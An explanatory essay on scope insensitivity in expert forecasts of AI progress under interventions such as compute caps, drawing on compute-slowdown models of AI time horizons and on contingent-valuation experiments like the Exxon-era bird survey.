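# Scope insensitivity in expert forecasts of AI under hypothetical interventions

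## What scope insensitivity is and what a forecast under an intervention says

Scope insensitivity is the tendency to give almost the same answer when valuing, predicting or estimating something, even when its stated size changes a great deal. The best-known examples come from surveys about paying to protect wildlife, in which people offered nearly equal sums to save a few thousand birds and a few hundred thousand. Experts who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) may do the same. Suppose a survey asks AI researchers in what year an AI system will first complete a software project that would take a skilled person a year. The question is the same for everyone, except that half of the researchers must assume that growth in the computing power behind AI, usually called "compute", falls by a quarter from now on, and the other half must assume that it falls by three quarters.

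Suppose both halves answer 2033. They may believe that compute has little effect on the date, which is a considered view that others can dispute. Or they may have read that compute slows down and answered for a slowdown in general, ignoring its size. We can't tell which happened from the dates alone.

At least one published model implies that the two dates should be far apart. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a measure called "time horizon" from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Time horizon is the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, and it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In the model, its growth rate is proportional to the growth rate of compute, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth. If the year-long project is six doublings away, AI reaches it in 3.5 years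 at the old pace, around 2030. With compute growth cut by a quarter, that takes about 4.7 years, until 2031. With compute growth cut by three quarters, it takes 14 years, until about 2040.

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that compute for experiments, not research labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. They acknowledge that this assumption is contestable. It rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI speeds up its own improvement without more hardware. When they add human researchers to the model in an appendix, the effect of compute growth shrinks but does not vanish. An expert can therefore defend dates much closer together than 2031 and 2040, but an expert who holds that compute matters will find it hard to defend the same date for both scenarios.

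### Scope, levels and tests

The *scope* of a question is the stated size of the thing being judged, which here is the share of compute growth that disappears. A *level* is one particular size, such as "growth falls by a quarter". An *intervention* is a change that comes from outside, such as a treaty that caps compute. A *baseline forecast* assumes no condition ("In what year will an AI system complete the project?"), while a *conditional forecast* assumes one ("In what year, if compute growth falls by a quarter?"). In forecasts published by METR (2025), experts and superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate forecasts in past tournaments) gave the probability of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, both unconditionally and assuming several hypothetical developments.

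The word "scope" comes from environmental economics. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) set up a panel under the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow. Its subject was contingent valuation, the practice of asking people in a survey what they would pay for a good that no market sells. The panel wanted such surveys to demonstrate "responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult", and economists came to call that demonstration a scope test, according to *Was the NOAA Panel Correct About Contingent Valuation?*

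A *scope test* compares answers to questions that differ only in size. It is *internal* if the same people see every size and *external* if different people see each size. The compute survey above is external. So is the test in Lopes and Kipperberg's *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation* (2020), which split respondents into four groups and asked each group what they would pay to prevent an oil spill of a different size in Arctic Norway, from small to very large. In an internal test, a person who has just priced a small spill can see that the size is changing, and may raise the next answer to be consistent. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who raised the charge of insensitivity at a 1984 workshop, argued that economists had missed the problem because their tests were internal.

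Scope tests are fairly easy to pass. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, points out that the usual test checks only whether people will pay more for more, not how much more. Kahneman reported that Toronto residents would pay "only slightly" more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in Muskoka, a small part of the province. Carson read the amounts off Kahneman's graph and found a gap of 50 per cent. Whether that is slight depends on how much the amount should have risen, and neither Kahneman nor Carson had a figure for that. Statistical significance is not a substitute, since it depends on the number of respondents. In the Norwegian survey, the only significant difference was between the small spill (1,086 kroner) and the very large one (1,869 kroner).

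*Plausible Responsiveness To Scope In Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, 2016) proposed measuring the *elasticity*, which is the percentage change in the answer for a one per cent change in the stated quantity. With two levels, it is the logarithm of the ratio of the answers divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the quantities. If a hundredfold increase in quantity doubles the answer, the elasticity is about 0.15. If the answer does not change, the elasticity is zero. Economists have not agreed on how large the elasticity must be to show adequate sensitivity to scope. Lopes and Kipperberg cite studies that accept anything reliably above zero and another that suggests thresholds of 0.2 or 0.5.

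Forecasts have an advantage here because a model of AI progress can supply the missing figure. In the compute example, the share of compute growth that remains falls from three quarters to one quarter and the wait triples from 56 to 168 months, so the elasticity of the wait with respect to remaining growth is minus one. Someone may reject the model, but the disagreement is then about AI rather than about what counts as "slightly".

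### A price, a forecast and an effect

What a flat answer means depends on the kind of question. The answer to "What is it worth to you?" is a valuation, the answers to "How likely is it?" and "When will it happen?" are forecasts, and the answer to "How much difference would the measure make?" is an estimated effect.

Lopes and Kipperberg collected 13 explanations from the literature for why valuations flatten, and several involve no mistake by the respondent. One is diminishing marginal utility, in which each further unit of a good adds less than the one before. In a study of giant panda conservation that they cite, people would pay $0.72 a hectare for the first five hectares and almost nothing for an extra hectare at 200. Another is limited budgets. A household has committed much of its income in the short run, so it has little left to spend on conservation, however many pandas are at stake.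 How steeply valuations rise also depends on how easily other goods can substitute for the one on offer.

None of that applies to a probability. Raising a forecast from 10 to 40 per cent uses up no money, and a forecaster can't have enough probability in the way someone can have enough panda habitat. A forecast can still level off for other reasons. A probability near zero or one has little room to move. A cut in compute may not slow progress if something else, such as data, is already the limit. Forecasters also learn little from a condition they already expect to be met. In METR's study, experts and superforecasters agreed that above-human AI scores on day-long tasks in RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, would not be very informative, since many expected AI to saturate the test by 2027 anyway. Unlike a personal preference for pandas, these reasons are claims about the world that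 a forecaster can state and others can check.

Some explanations based on survey design apply to forecasts as well as prices. Respondents sometimes doubt that a large programme will go ahead, and so offer less for it than its size would suggest. A researcher asked to assume a three-quarters cut in compute growth may likewise doubt that any government could enforce it, and may answer for a smaller, less strictly enforced cut. Carson describes a related problem. A surveyor tells one group that buying a habitat will protect five endangered species, and another group that it will protect two. People in the second group may reason that the same land protects all five anyway. If so, both groups are pricing the same good, and their equal answers are not a mistake. People may also use a coarser scale than the surveyor intended, so that they treat "a quarter" and "three quarters" alike as "a lot less".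 This last case is much closer to what critics mean by insensitivity.

An estimated effect is the difference between a conditional forecast and the baseline, whether the forecaster states it or an analyst calculates it. If the baseline is 2030 and both conditional dates are 2033, the researchers have responded to the intervention by three years but have not responded to its size. A study with a baseline and only one level of the intervention can detect the first response but not the second. The conditional pilots in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models forecast events in a simulated world, have this design. They compare baseline forecasts with forecasts that assume an extra 500 gold in a government's treasury, and they don't test a second amount.

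Analysts can also make the opposite mistake. Against a baseline of 2030, forecasts of 2031 and 2033 imply delays of one year and three years, which is the same ratio as a quarter to three quarters. An analyst who compares only the calendar years will miss this, because the two dates look nearly the same.

These forecasts suppose that a change is imposed, which is different from learning that it has happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives the classic example of low air pressure, which causes both a falling barometer and a storm. A falling barometer is therefore a reason to expect a storm, but forcing the mercury down would not cause one. Similarly, learning that compute growth fell by three quarters would be a reason to suspect a war or a collapse in investment, while supposing that a treaty capped it leaves the other causes unchanged. Eva, Shear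 and Fitelson's *Four Approaches to Supposition* describes a traditional account that ties this contrast to the indicative and subjunctive moods.

### Who uses these forecasts

Governments, AI companies and funders all have to decide how large a measure to take. A ministry may choose between a mild and a severe cap on compute, a company between delaying a model for a month and for a year, and a foundation between funding ten safety researchers and a hundred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts, meant to identify the most promising policies, among the institute's main lines of work. From May 2022 to October 2023, the institute also tried out "conditional trees", a method for generating questions useful to decision-makers, with the risks of advanced AI as the test case.

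*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) goes further and proposes using the forecast itself to trigger regulation. An outside body or government agency would build forecasting models with read-only access to the leading AI companies' code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate, for instance, the probability of a biological disaster within one, three, six and twelve months if a company deploys its system. The length of the window is also a kind of scope. Unless nearly all of the danger falls in the first month, a forecaster that gives the same probability for one month and for twelve is wrong about at least one of them, and a regulator relying on that probability would act too early or too late.

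Flat forecasts can mislead policymakers by making the smallest measure look as effective as the largest. The researchers who answered 2033 twice expect either cap to delay the project by about three years. Suppose the model of Whitfill and colleagues is right, and the mild cap would delay it by 14 months and the severe one by ten and a half years. A government that relied on the survey might choose the mild cap because it seems to achieve the same delay with much less restriction, and it would then get well under half of the delay it expected. Opponents of any cap could use the same survey to argue, also wrongly, that even a mild one postpones the benefits of AI by three years.

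Demand for conditional forecasts is likely to grow. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make eight recommendations, one of which is to link forecasts to strategic choices. They define artificial general intelligence mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They argue that decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because a forecast does not show how a decision would affect the outcome. An official who hears that an event has a 20 per cent chance learns little about whether a particular course of action would change that figure. They want forecasters to build their work around conditional questions about how timelines or capabilities would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios. They would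 combine this with scenario planning, and they expect it to need direction from senior officials because it rarely emerges through ad hoc processes. Their advice is mainly for US policymakers in the executive branch, Congress and the national security community.

Sarma and colleagues do not discuss whether experts' answers to such questions would track the size of the investment or the strictness of the agreement. Their research agenda includes sensitivity analysis of forecasting models, which means changing an assumption and measuring how much the output changes, but it includes no similar test for human forecasters and no item on conditional questions. They do recommend standard question formats, because a change of wording can shift experts' median date by decades. With wording effects that large, comparing answers to two conditional questions written separately by different teams cannot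 show how experts respond to size, even if one question describes a small cut in compute and the other a large one.

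## How much a forecast should change with the size of an intervention

Experts who forecast 2033 under both a mild cap on compute and a severe one have made a mistake only if the two dates should differ. Probability theory can answer only a small part of that question. The rest requires a model of how the size of an intervention affects the outcome, and models of AI progress differ on this. The *benchmark response* is the change in a forecast that a stated model, or a rule of probability, implies for a given change in the size of the intervention.

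### Requirements that need no model

Suppose an expert gives the probability that AI completes the year-long software project by the end of 2032, under caps of different severity. As the cap tightens, the probability should fall or stay the same. If it falls under a mild cap and rises again under a severe one, the expert should be able to explain why. Such a reversal is hard to explain in forecasts of when AI will gain a capability, but easier in forecasts of risk. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes how an international slowdown could leave a great deal of compute idle, and AI could then advance very fast if the agreement dissolved. Someone who finds this convincing might think a strict treaty more dangerous than a mild one. A tester therefore has to decide the expected direction for each outcome before anyone answers.

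An intervention of size zero should leave the baseline forecast unchanged. "Growth falls by 0 per cent from what you expect" describes such an intervention, but "Compute growth continues at its present rate" may not, because many forecasters already expect growth to slow. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), for instance, assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. For someone with this expectation, holding growth at today's rate means an acceleration, and the conditional date should be earlier than the baseline.

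Conditional forecasts, weighted by the probability of each condition, must also average to the unconditional forecast. Suppose the expert sees a 50 per cent chance that compute growth holds up, a 30 per cent chance that it falls by a quarter and a 20 per cent chance that it falls by three quarters. If the expert's probabilities for the project are 60, 45 and 10 per cent in those three cases, the baseline has to be 45.5 per cent. An expert who gives a baseline of 60 per cent must revise at least one number. Even a tester who doesn't know the weights knows the baseline must lie between 10 and 60 per cent. Median dates do not average in this way, but the baseline median must fall between the earliest and latest conditional medians.

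The averaging rule also limits the size of a response. If the baseline is 20 per cent and the condition has an even chance of holding, the conditional forecast cannot exceed 40 per cent, because half of any higher figure would be more than the baseline.

Strictly, the rule applies to forecasts made after learning that a condition holds, rather than forecasts that suppose someone imposes it. Forecasts under interventions are guaranteed to average to the baseline only if nothing that determines the size of the cut also affects AI progress in some other way, for example when the size is chosen at random.

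An expert who gives the same forecast, say 60 per cent, under every cap and with no cap mentioned still meets all of these requirements.

### A longer period at constant risk

Time has the simplest benchmark of any kind of size, and researchers have tested forecasters on it outside AI. A *hazard* is the rate at which an event occurs, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard is constant and the chance of the event over one period is *p*, then the chance that it does not happen in two periods is (1 − *p*)², and the chance that it does is 1 − (1 − *p*)². A 10 per cent chance over one year therefore becomes 19 per cent over two, 41 per cent over five and 65 per cent over ten. Doubling the period nearly doubles a small probability but raises a large one by a smaller proportion, so 50 per cent becomes 75 per cent.

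The same arithmetic applies to a measure that lowers the hazard. AI Futures Project gives an example in which AI development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and a regime of safety assessments lowers that to about 40 per cent. If the hazard is constant over time, halving it reduces the probability from 75 per cent to 50, and quartering it reduces the probability to 29. Ending at 40 per cent requires removing 63 per cent of the hazard. An expert who moves from 75 per cent to 50 for a measure that halves the hazard has therefore adjusted fully, although the probability has fallen by only a third.

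The example then converts the 40 per cent into a limit of roughly 1 per cent a month for each of three leading companies. The relevant stretch of development would take 18 months at full speed, which is 54 company-months for the three companies, and 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ is 42 per cent. Adding the monthly percentages would give 54 per cent.

The hazard may well vary over time. AI Futures Project suggests that the early months might be safer than the later ones, in which case doubling the period more than doubles the risk. Uncertainty about the hazard makes the forecast rise more slowly than under a constant hazard, because surviving the early years is evidence that there was never any danger. Someone who thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 20 per cent or zero will say 10 per cent for one year and 18 for two, close to the constant-hazard figures, but only 45 per cent for ten years, where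 the constant hazard gives 65. A tester who marks the 45 per cent as scope insensitivity would be mistaking this uncertainty for a failure to consider the length of the period.

### A power law from inputs to progress

In many models of research, output is proportional to an input raised to a power β, which is the elasticity of output with respect to that input. If a fraction *s* of the input remains, a fraction *s*^β of the output remains.

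METR's model has this form, with research output depending on human labour and compute. The midpoints of its ranges for the two powers are about 0.2 for labour and 0.7 for compute, though the note describes the ranges as "basically educated guesses". Surveys of AI researchers also imply elasticities, but these midpoints are enough to show how different the benchmarks for two inputs can be.

| Share of the input that remains | Output lost, labour (β = 0.2) | Output lost, compute (β = 0.7) |
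|---|---|---|
| One half | 13% | 38% |
| One quarter | 24% | 62% |
| One tenth | 37% | 80% |

On these figures, an expert who expects about the same slowdown in research with half the researchers as with a quarter of them is off by only 11 percentage points, which a small survey could easily miss. An expert who gave the same pair of answers about compute would be off by 24 points.

The losses in the table are in the current rate of research and don't translate directly into dates. Suppose a disaster destroys half of all AI compute, but compute then grows 2.6-fold a year as before, returning to its old level in about nine months. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, AI progress would then stay about nine months behind schedule. Losing three quarters of compute would delay progress by 17 months, and losing nine tenths would delay it by 29 months. The delay here rises with the logarithm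 of the factor by which compute is cut, so each further halving adds about nine months.

### Slower growth in compute

A cut in the *growth* of compute has a far larger effect than a one-time cut, because the shortfall widens every year. Whitfill and colleagues derive their proportional relationship from the way an AI system's time horizon depends on its "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also use compute, and improvements may get harder to find as the algorithms get better. When experimental compute grows steadily, the growth rate of efficiency settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experimental compute grow together, the growth rates of both parts of effective compute are therefore proportional to the growth rate of total compute.

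The last step converts effective compute to time horizon. Both time horizon and compute grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which in this model can only happen if a given percentage increase in effective compute always produces a fixed percentage increase in time horizon. The paper tests this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope fitted the data well (R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute). The trend flattened somewhat at the top, and the paper does not call the evidence decisive.

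A milestone four doublings away, such as going from one-hour tasks to 16-hour tasks, takes 28 months to reach at seven months per doubling. If compute growth halves, the relationship implies that each doubling takes 14 months, so the milestone takes 56 months, a delay of 28 months. If growth falls to a quarter, each doubling takes 28 months, so the milestone takes 112 months, a delay of 84 months. The delay is three times as long in the second case, although the cut is only one and a half times as large (75 per cent instead of 50). In general, if the milestone is *T* months away without the cut and a share *s* of compute growth remains, the delay is *T* × (1/*s* − 1) months.

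An expert who scales the delay in proportion to the cut, from 28 months to 42, has taken the cut's size into account but still gives only half of the benchmark response. This expert would pass a test that checks only whether the two answers differ.

The benchmark delays are proportional to *T*, so they depend on how soon the expert expects the milestone without a cut. Many forecasters already consider the seven-month doubling time out of date. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, mentions a more recent pace of about four months. That pace would put the milestone 16 months away and make the delays 16 and 48 months, but their ratio would still be one to three. Comparing each expert's delays with that expert's own baseline is therefore safer than comparing everyone's dates with one fixed set of dates.

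Accounting for human researchers makes the estimated slowdown smaller. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if staff numbers keep growing at their past rate, halving compute growth would cut the growth of time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. By the same formula, reducing compute growth to a quarter would cut it by roughly 67 per cent. The delays for the four doublings become about 23 and 58 months respectively, so including researchers shortens the delay much more for the larger cut.

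The main forecast uses OpenAI's own projection of its spending on compute up to 2030, in which growth stays near its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. The slowdown delays AI's ability to do tasks that take a person a month from 2029 to 2033 at 50 per cent reliability, and by seven years at 80 per cent reliability. It mostly affects harder milestones, because AI reaches the easier ones while compute is still growing fast. If returns to compute diminish, as the flattening in the two model families suggests they might, the delays are longer. For week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability, the delay grows from two years to seven. Even within one model, then, the same slowdown delays different milestones by different amounts, so experts should give a different delay for a week-long task than for a year-long one.

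Whitfill and colleagues say that their model holds only until a software-only singularity begins, and evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI is already speeding up its own development. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If AI labour can double the pace, compute was not the only thing holding research back. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds mixed evidence on whether AI labour could keep accelerating research with a fixed stock of compute. The limited data suggest that it could not if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow, but it is unclear whether they do.

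### Models with labour as well as compute

The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also starts from METR's trend in time horizon, but allows the trend to speed up or slow down. Progress slows if compute or staff grows more slowly. It speeds up as AI research is automated, and could also speed up because successive doublings of time horizon could get easier. The model's first milestone is an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. After that, the model tracks "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

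In the AI Futures Project's model, labour and experimental compute can partly replace each other. METR describes them as slight complements, meaning that more of either helps with diminishing returns, and even unlimited compute would not bring unlimited progress. Slower compute growth still delays progress, because it leads to smaller training runs, fewer experiments and later automation, but it is not the only factor that determines the rate of progress. If compute stops growing altogether, the formula of Whitfill and colleagues gives an infinite delay, whereas in the AI Futures Project's model labour can still move research forward. In 38 per cent of the model's simulations, once AI has fully automated AI research, better research taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the one before, with no extra compute. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 per cent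 longer than the last, so progress slows but does not stop.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, go further and hold compute fixed throughout. Their simulation begins when AI has fully automated AI research, so that better software provides more AI labour, which improves the software again. They think it about 60 per cent likely that this loop would compress more than three years of progress at recent rates into less than one, though they describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. If an expert shares their view and expects full automation soon, a cap that only slows the growth of compute would have little time to take effect, and its severity would matter less than in the compute-slowdown model.

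Data from AI companies have not settled how far labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the *elasticity of substitution* between the two, which measures how readily one input replaces the other. The estimate is based on how the ratio of research compute to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above one, and research needs them in fixed proportions if it is zero.

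Whitfill and Wu got an estimate of 2.58 using raw compute. Because experiments near the frontier need more compute as models get larger, they also made an estimate using the number of such experiments the compute could run. That estimate was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Both estimates rest on 27 observations and on the coarse assumption that research compute was always a third of training compute, and they do not say which estimate is right.

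The choice of elasticity matters most for severe cuts in compute. Suppose that labour and compute start with equal weight in research, and that frontier models stay the same size. With an elasticity of 2.58, cutting compute to a tenth leaves 46 per cent of the research, and cutting it to a hundredth leaves 35 per cent. With fixed proportions, the figures are 10 per cent and 1 per cent. One expert could therefore answer that going from a tenth to a hundredth reduces research modestly, another that it reduces research tenfold, and both could cite results from the same paper.

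### When a flat answer is correct

The high-substitution case is an example of *saturation*, in which most of the possible effect has already happened, so a larger intervention has little left to change. Saturation also affects interventions that add something. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how research can run short of human labour if AI agents can do only some parts of it. More computing power for running agents then adds less and less. Someone who expects humans to remain the bottleneck could reasonably give similar forecasts for a tenfold and a hundredfold increase in the number of agents.

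In METR's model, varying the share of research output that depends on labour from 12 to 35 per cent hardly changes the date at which AI automates 99 per cent of AI research, because labour and compute are both growing so fast that it matters little which counts for more. By contrast, METR notes that one setting in the AI Futures Project's model, which controls how much harder or easier each doubling of time horizon becomes, can move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Experts who respond strongly to one quantity and weakly to another may have a model like these in mind.

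*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) provides the most direct evidence that the size of a compute cap has little effect on algorithmic progress. Barnett listed 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute that the original researchers used for each. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a limit of eight Nvidia H100 AI chips. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computing operations, so even a very strict cap on total operations would have allowed them. This evidence suggests that doubling a cap makes little difference, so an expert who knows it could reasonably forecast similar rates of algorithmic progress under the original cap and the doubled one.

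The argument has limits. Barnett counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later testing at scale. Among innovations that used a significant amount of compute, the total compute used also more than doubled each year. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s. Finally, the study covers the invention of algorithms, but a cap would also limit the training of the models that use them. A flat forecast for algorithms therefore does not justify a flat forecast for what AI can do.

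*Thresholds* produce flat stretches with a sharp change between them. Suppose research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions, and a company has twice as much compute as its researchers can use. Losing a tenth of its compute doesn't reduce its output, and neither does losing half, but losing three quarters halves it. The same experts, with the same beliefs, would therefore show no response to the size of the loss in a survey that used only the first two levels, and a large response in one that used only the last two.

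The third reason is *risk from other sources*, which an intervention may not reduce. In the earlier example, three companies each run a 1 per cent risk a month, for a total of 42 per cent over 18 months. If one company makes its systems ten times safer and the others do nothing, the total falls to 32 per cent. If it makes them a hundred times safer, the total is still above 30 per cent, because almost all of the remaining risk comes from the other two companies.

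Other countries can limit the delay in the same way. AI Futures Project estimates that if the United States halted AI development, China would take about a year to catch up, so US regulation alone can delay AI by at most about a year unless China slows down as well. On that view, forecasts of when *anyone* builds a given system should be much the same for a three-year US pause and a ten-year one, but forecasts of when a US company builds it should differ by years. If the question is only "when will AI be able to...", an expert could forecast when anyone builds the system while the analyst scores the answer as a forecast for US companies.

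The two groups who both answered 2033 therefore fail the scope test under the model of Whitfill and colleagues, but might pass under one with strong feedback from AI labour. A scope test can show that experts respond too little only if the tester has stated the benchmark, which consists of the model, its input values and the baseline from which the change starts. Anyone can check the direction and coherence of forecasts without first deciding how much compute matters. Direction can be checked by seeing whether forecasts move the expected way as a cap tightens, and coherence by seeing whether an expert's conditional probabilities average to the baseline.

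## Valuation experiments: paying to save 2,000 or 200,000 birds

Economists have argued since the 1980s about answers that barely change with the quantity in the question, partly because they had no agreed benchmark for judging them. Their experiments are still a useful precedent for testing forecasters because the best ones changed one number in a question and kept the rest of the wording the same.

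A contingent valuation survey describes a programme, such as protecting a wetland, and explains how households would pay for it, usually through higher taxes or prices. Respondents then state the most their household would pay (an *open-ended* question) or say whether it would pay a particular sum (a *yes-or-no* question). Analysts multiply the average amount by the number of households to get the programme's value to the public. For some goods, they can compare the result with behaviour. For example, the amount anglers spend to reach a lake gives some indication of how much they value it. There is no such behaviour to compare with for *nonuse value*, the value people place on things they never use, such as seabirds on a coast they will never visit.

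Nonuse value became a legal issue in 1989. In March the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska, and that year a US appeals court ruled in *Ohio v. Interior* that damages for pollution should include nonuse losses that could be measured reliably, though it did not define "reliably". Exxon expected the authorities to base their claim on a contingent valuation survey, and hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute to investigate the method.

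### The bird survey

The best-known experiment from that work is by Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992), in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. One of the team had read in a newspaper that more birds died by landing in waste-oil ponds in the Central Flyway, a migration route over the middle of the United States, than in the Exxon Valdez spill. The ponds were a simple subject and less emotional than the spill.

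In May and June 1991, recruiters approached shoppers in two malls, one in the southern suburbs of Atlanta and the other in Gainesville, a more rural area to the north. They excluded full-time students, who often think of their parents' income when answering questions about spending. Atlanta lies outside the Central Flyway, so few shoppers would have hunted or watched these birds. In all, 1,205 unpaid participants filled in a booklet, which took 10 to 12 minutes.

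Recruiters handed out three versions of the booklet at random. The versions differed only in the number of waterfowl that died in the ponds each year (about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000) and the matching share of the flyway's 8.5 million birds ("much less than 1 percent", "less than 1 percent" or "about 2 percent"). In all three, new regulations would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting, and oil companies would pass the cost on to consumers. After a reminder about income, expenses and other uses for the money, the booklet asked for the most that the household "would agree to pay each year in higher prices" to prevent those deaths. The team avoided the usual phrase "willing to pay" because it had confused people in trials.

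| Answers included | 2,000 birds | 20,000 birds | 200,000 birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, outliers removed | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| Outliers kept | $162 | $127 | $134 |
| Top and bottom 5% removed | $79 | $92 | $90 |
| Top and bottom 10% removed | $47 | $63 | $62 |

The median in the main analysis was $25 for all three versions. The average was a tenth higher for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, an elasticity of 0.02. If a million households would each pay these averages, saving 2,000 birds would be worth $80 million a year, or $40,000 a bird, and saving 200,000 would be worth $88 million, or $440 a bird. A court that set damages this way would charge nearly the same for a spill that killed a hundred times as many birds.

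Exxon paid for the study, and two of the researchers later gave slightly different accounts of the company's influence. Kevin Boyle wrote that Exxon did not pressure the team or guide its choice of what to investigate. William Desvousges recalled that Exxon had sent its economists a list of ideas it wanted to pursue, and that the team's proposals responded to several of them. He also wrote that he had expected the survey to pass "such a simple test". The team published its questionnaires and the results of several ways of cleaning the data, so critics could do their own analysis.

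### Extreme answers and question formats

The main analysis left out 29 per cent of the answers. Most of these were blank or not a number. Others were zeros from people who objected to the exercise, for example because they thought oil companies should pay. The team also dropped 18 implausibly large sums, nearly all of them more than a quarter of the respondent's income. They removed another 31 answers, all but one of them for $1,000 or more, using a statistical rule for finding answers with undue influence on the results.

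With the 31 outliers back in, the average for 2,000 birds doubles and becomes the highest of the three, so the flat result did not come from deleting people who would have paid a lot to save many birds. Removing a tenth of the answers from each end makes the survey look somewhat more sensitive to scope, because the average then rises by a third between 2,000 and 20,000 birds, though no further at 200,000. Carson, a leading defender of contingent valuation, fitted a line to these trimmed figures and found a statistically significant increase with the share of birds saved. He still conceded that the survey should probably count as evidence of insensitivity, if one accepts a quick survey of shoppers as evidence.

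The way the survey described size may partly explain this result. The three numbers are about 0.02, 0.2 and 2.4 per cent of the flyway's birds, a hundredfold range that "much less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent" do not convey. In focus groups for an earlier study, people often worked out percentages when given only absolute numbers, so many shoppers may well have judged the problem by its percentage and seen a small loss in all three versions.

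The survey also had little power to detect a modest response. In the 2,000-bird version, the standard deviation was $187, more than twice the average. After adjusting for respondents' characteristics, Desvousges and colleagues estimated averages of $59 for 2,000 birds and $71 for 200,000. They calculated that this gap would have been statistically significant with about 1,000 usable answers per version, but the survey had fewer than 300. A larger survey could therefore have passed the test with the same weak response, an elasticity of only 0.04.

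David Schkade and John Payne later gave the questionnaire to 87 people and asked them to think aloud as they answered. They too reported no significant difference between the versions. Carson pointed out that their test looked for any difference rather than for an increase with the number of birds, and that a few very large answers dominated the averages. When he regressed the logarithm of each payment on the number of birds, he found a significant increase. By his regression, people would pay about twice as much for 200,000 birds as for 2,000, an elasticity of roughly 0.15. Some versions had fewer than 30 usable answers, so this is only weak evidence that the lack of an increase among the shoppers was a fluke. It does suggest that how much payments rise with the number of birds depends on how carefully people answer, or on how an analyst treats the largest sums.

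The bird survey used only open-ended questions. To find out whether the format mattered, Desvousges and colleagues ran a second survey, which asked 1,607 shoppers about oil-spill response centres. Some respondents said what they would pay for local centres that could handle spills of less than 50,000 gallons. Others said what they would pay for the same local centres plus regional ones for larger spills. In the open-ended version, people offered an average of $144 for the smaller programme and $95 for the larger one, although the team had predicted they would offer more for the larger one.

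The yes-or-no version produced much larger sums. When asked whether they would pay $1,000 a year, 34 per cent of respondents agreed, whereas only 3 per cent of those who chose their own figure offered that much. But the yes-or-no version did not produce a higher value for the larger programme either.

Carson objected that the survey had changed more than the size of the programme. Respondents read that the local centres would prevent 90 per cent of the damage from smaller spills, but the regional centres would prevent only 75 per cent of the damage from larger ones. They may have concluded that the larger programme was less effective. That could explain why people would pay the same amount for both programmes, but it doesn't explain well why the average was one third lower for the larger programme, since it included everything in the smaller one.

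### Rescue equipment and wilderness

In 1992, Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch described a related problem they called *embedding*, in which people offer much less for a good as part of a larger package than on its own. They asked three groups by telephone how much they would pay for public services. The first group offered an average of $136 for environmental services in general, then $29 for better disaster preparation, and then $14 for rescue equipment and staff. The second group started with disaster preparation and offered an average of $152, then $75 for rescue. The third group was asked only about rescue and offered an average of $123.

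Carson argues that ordinary economics predicts a fall like the one from $123 to $14 in what people would pay for rescue. Someone who has already agreed to pay for environmental services and disaster preparation has less money left and, if the services can partly replace each other, less need for rescue. The order of the questions therefore affects even the answers of people who consider size carefully.

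The test of scope compares the first answers from each group, which averaged $136 for the broadest service (environmental services), $152 for the narrower one (disaster preparation) and $123 for the narrowest (rescue). *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation* (Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues, 2001) reports that Kahneman and Knetsch found no significant difference between them. Carson replies that the first group had little reason to think "environmental services" included disaster preparation, which the survey described at length only to the second group. The average did fall between disaster preparation and rescue, and the median halved from $50 to $25. With only 66 to 78 people in each group, these results are weak evidence for either side.

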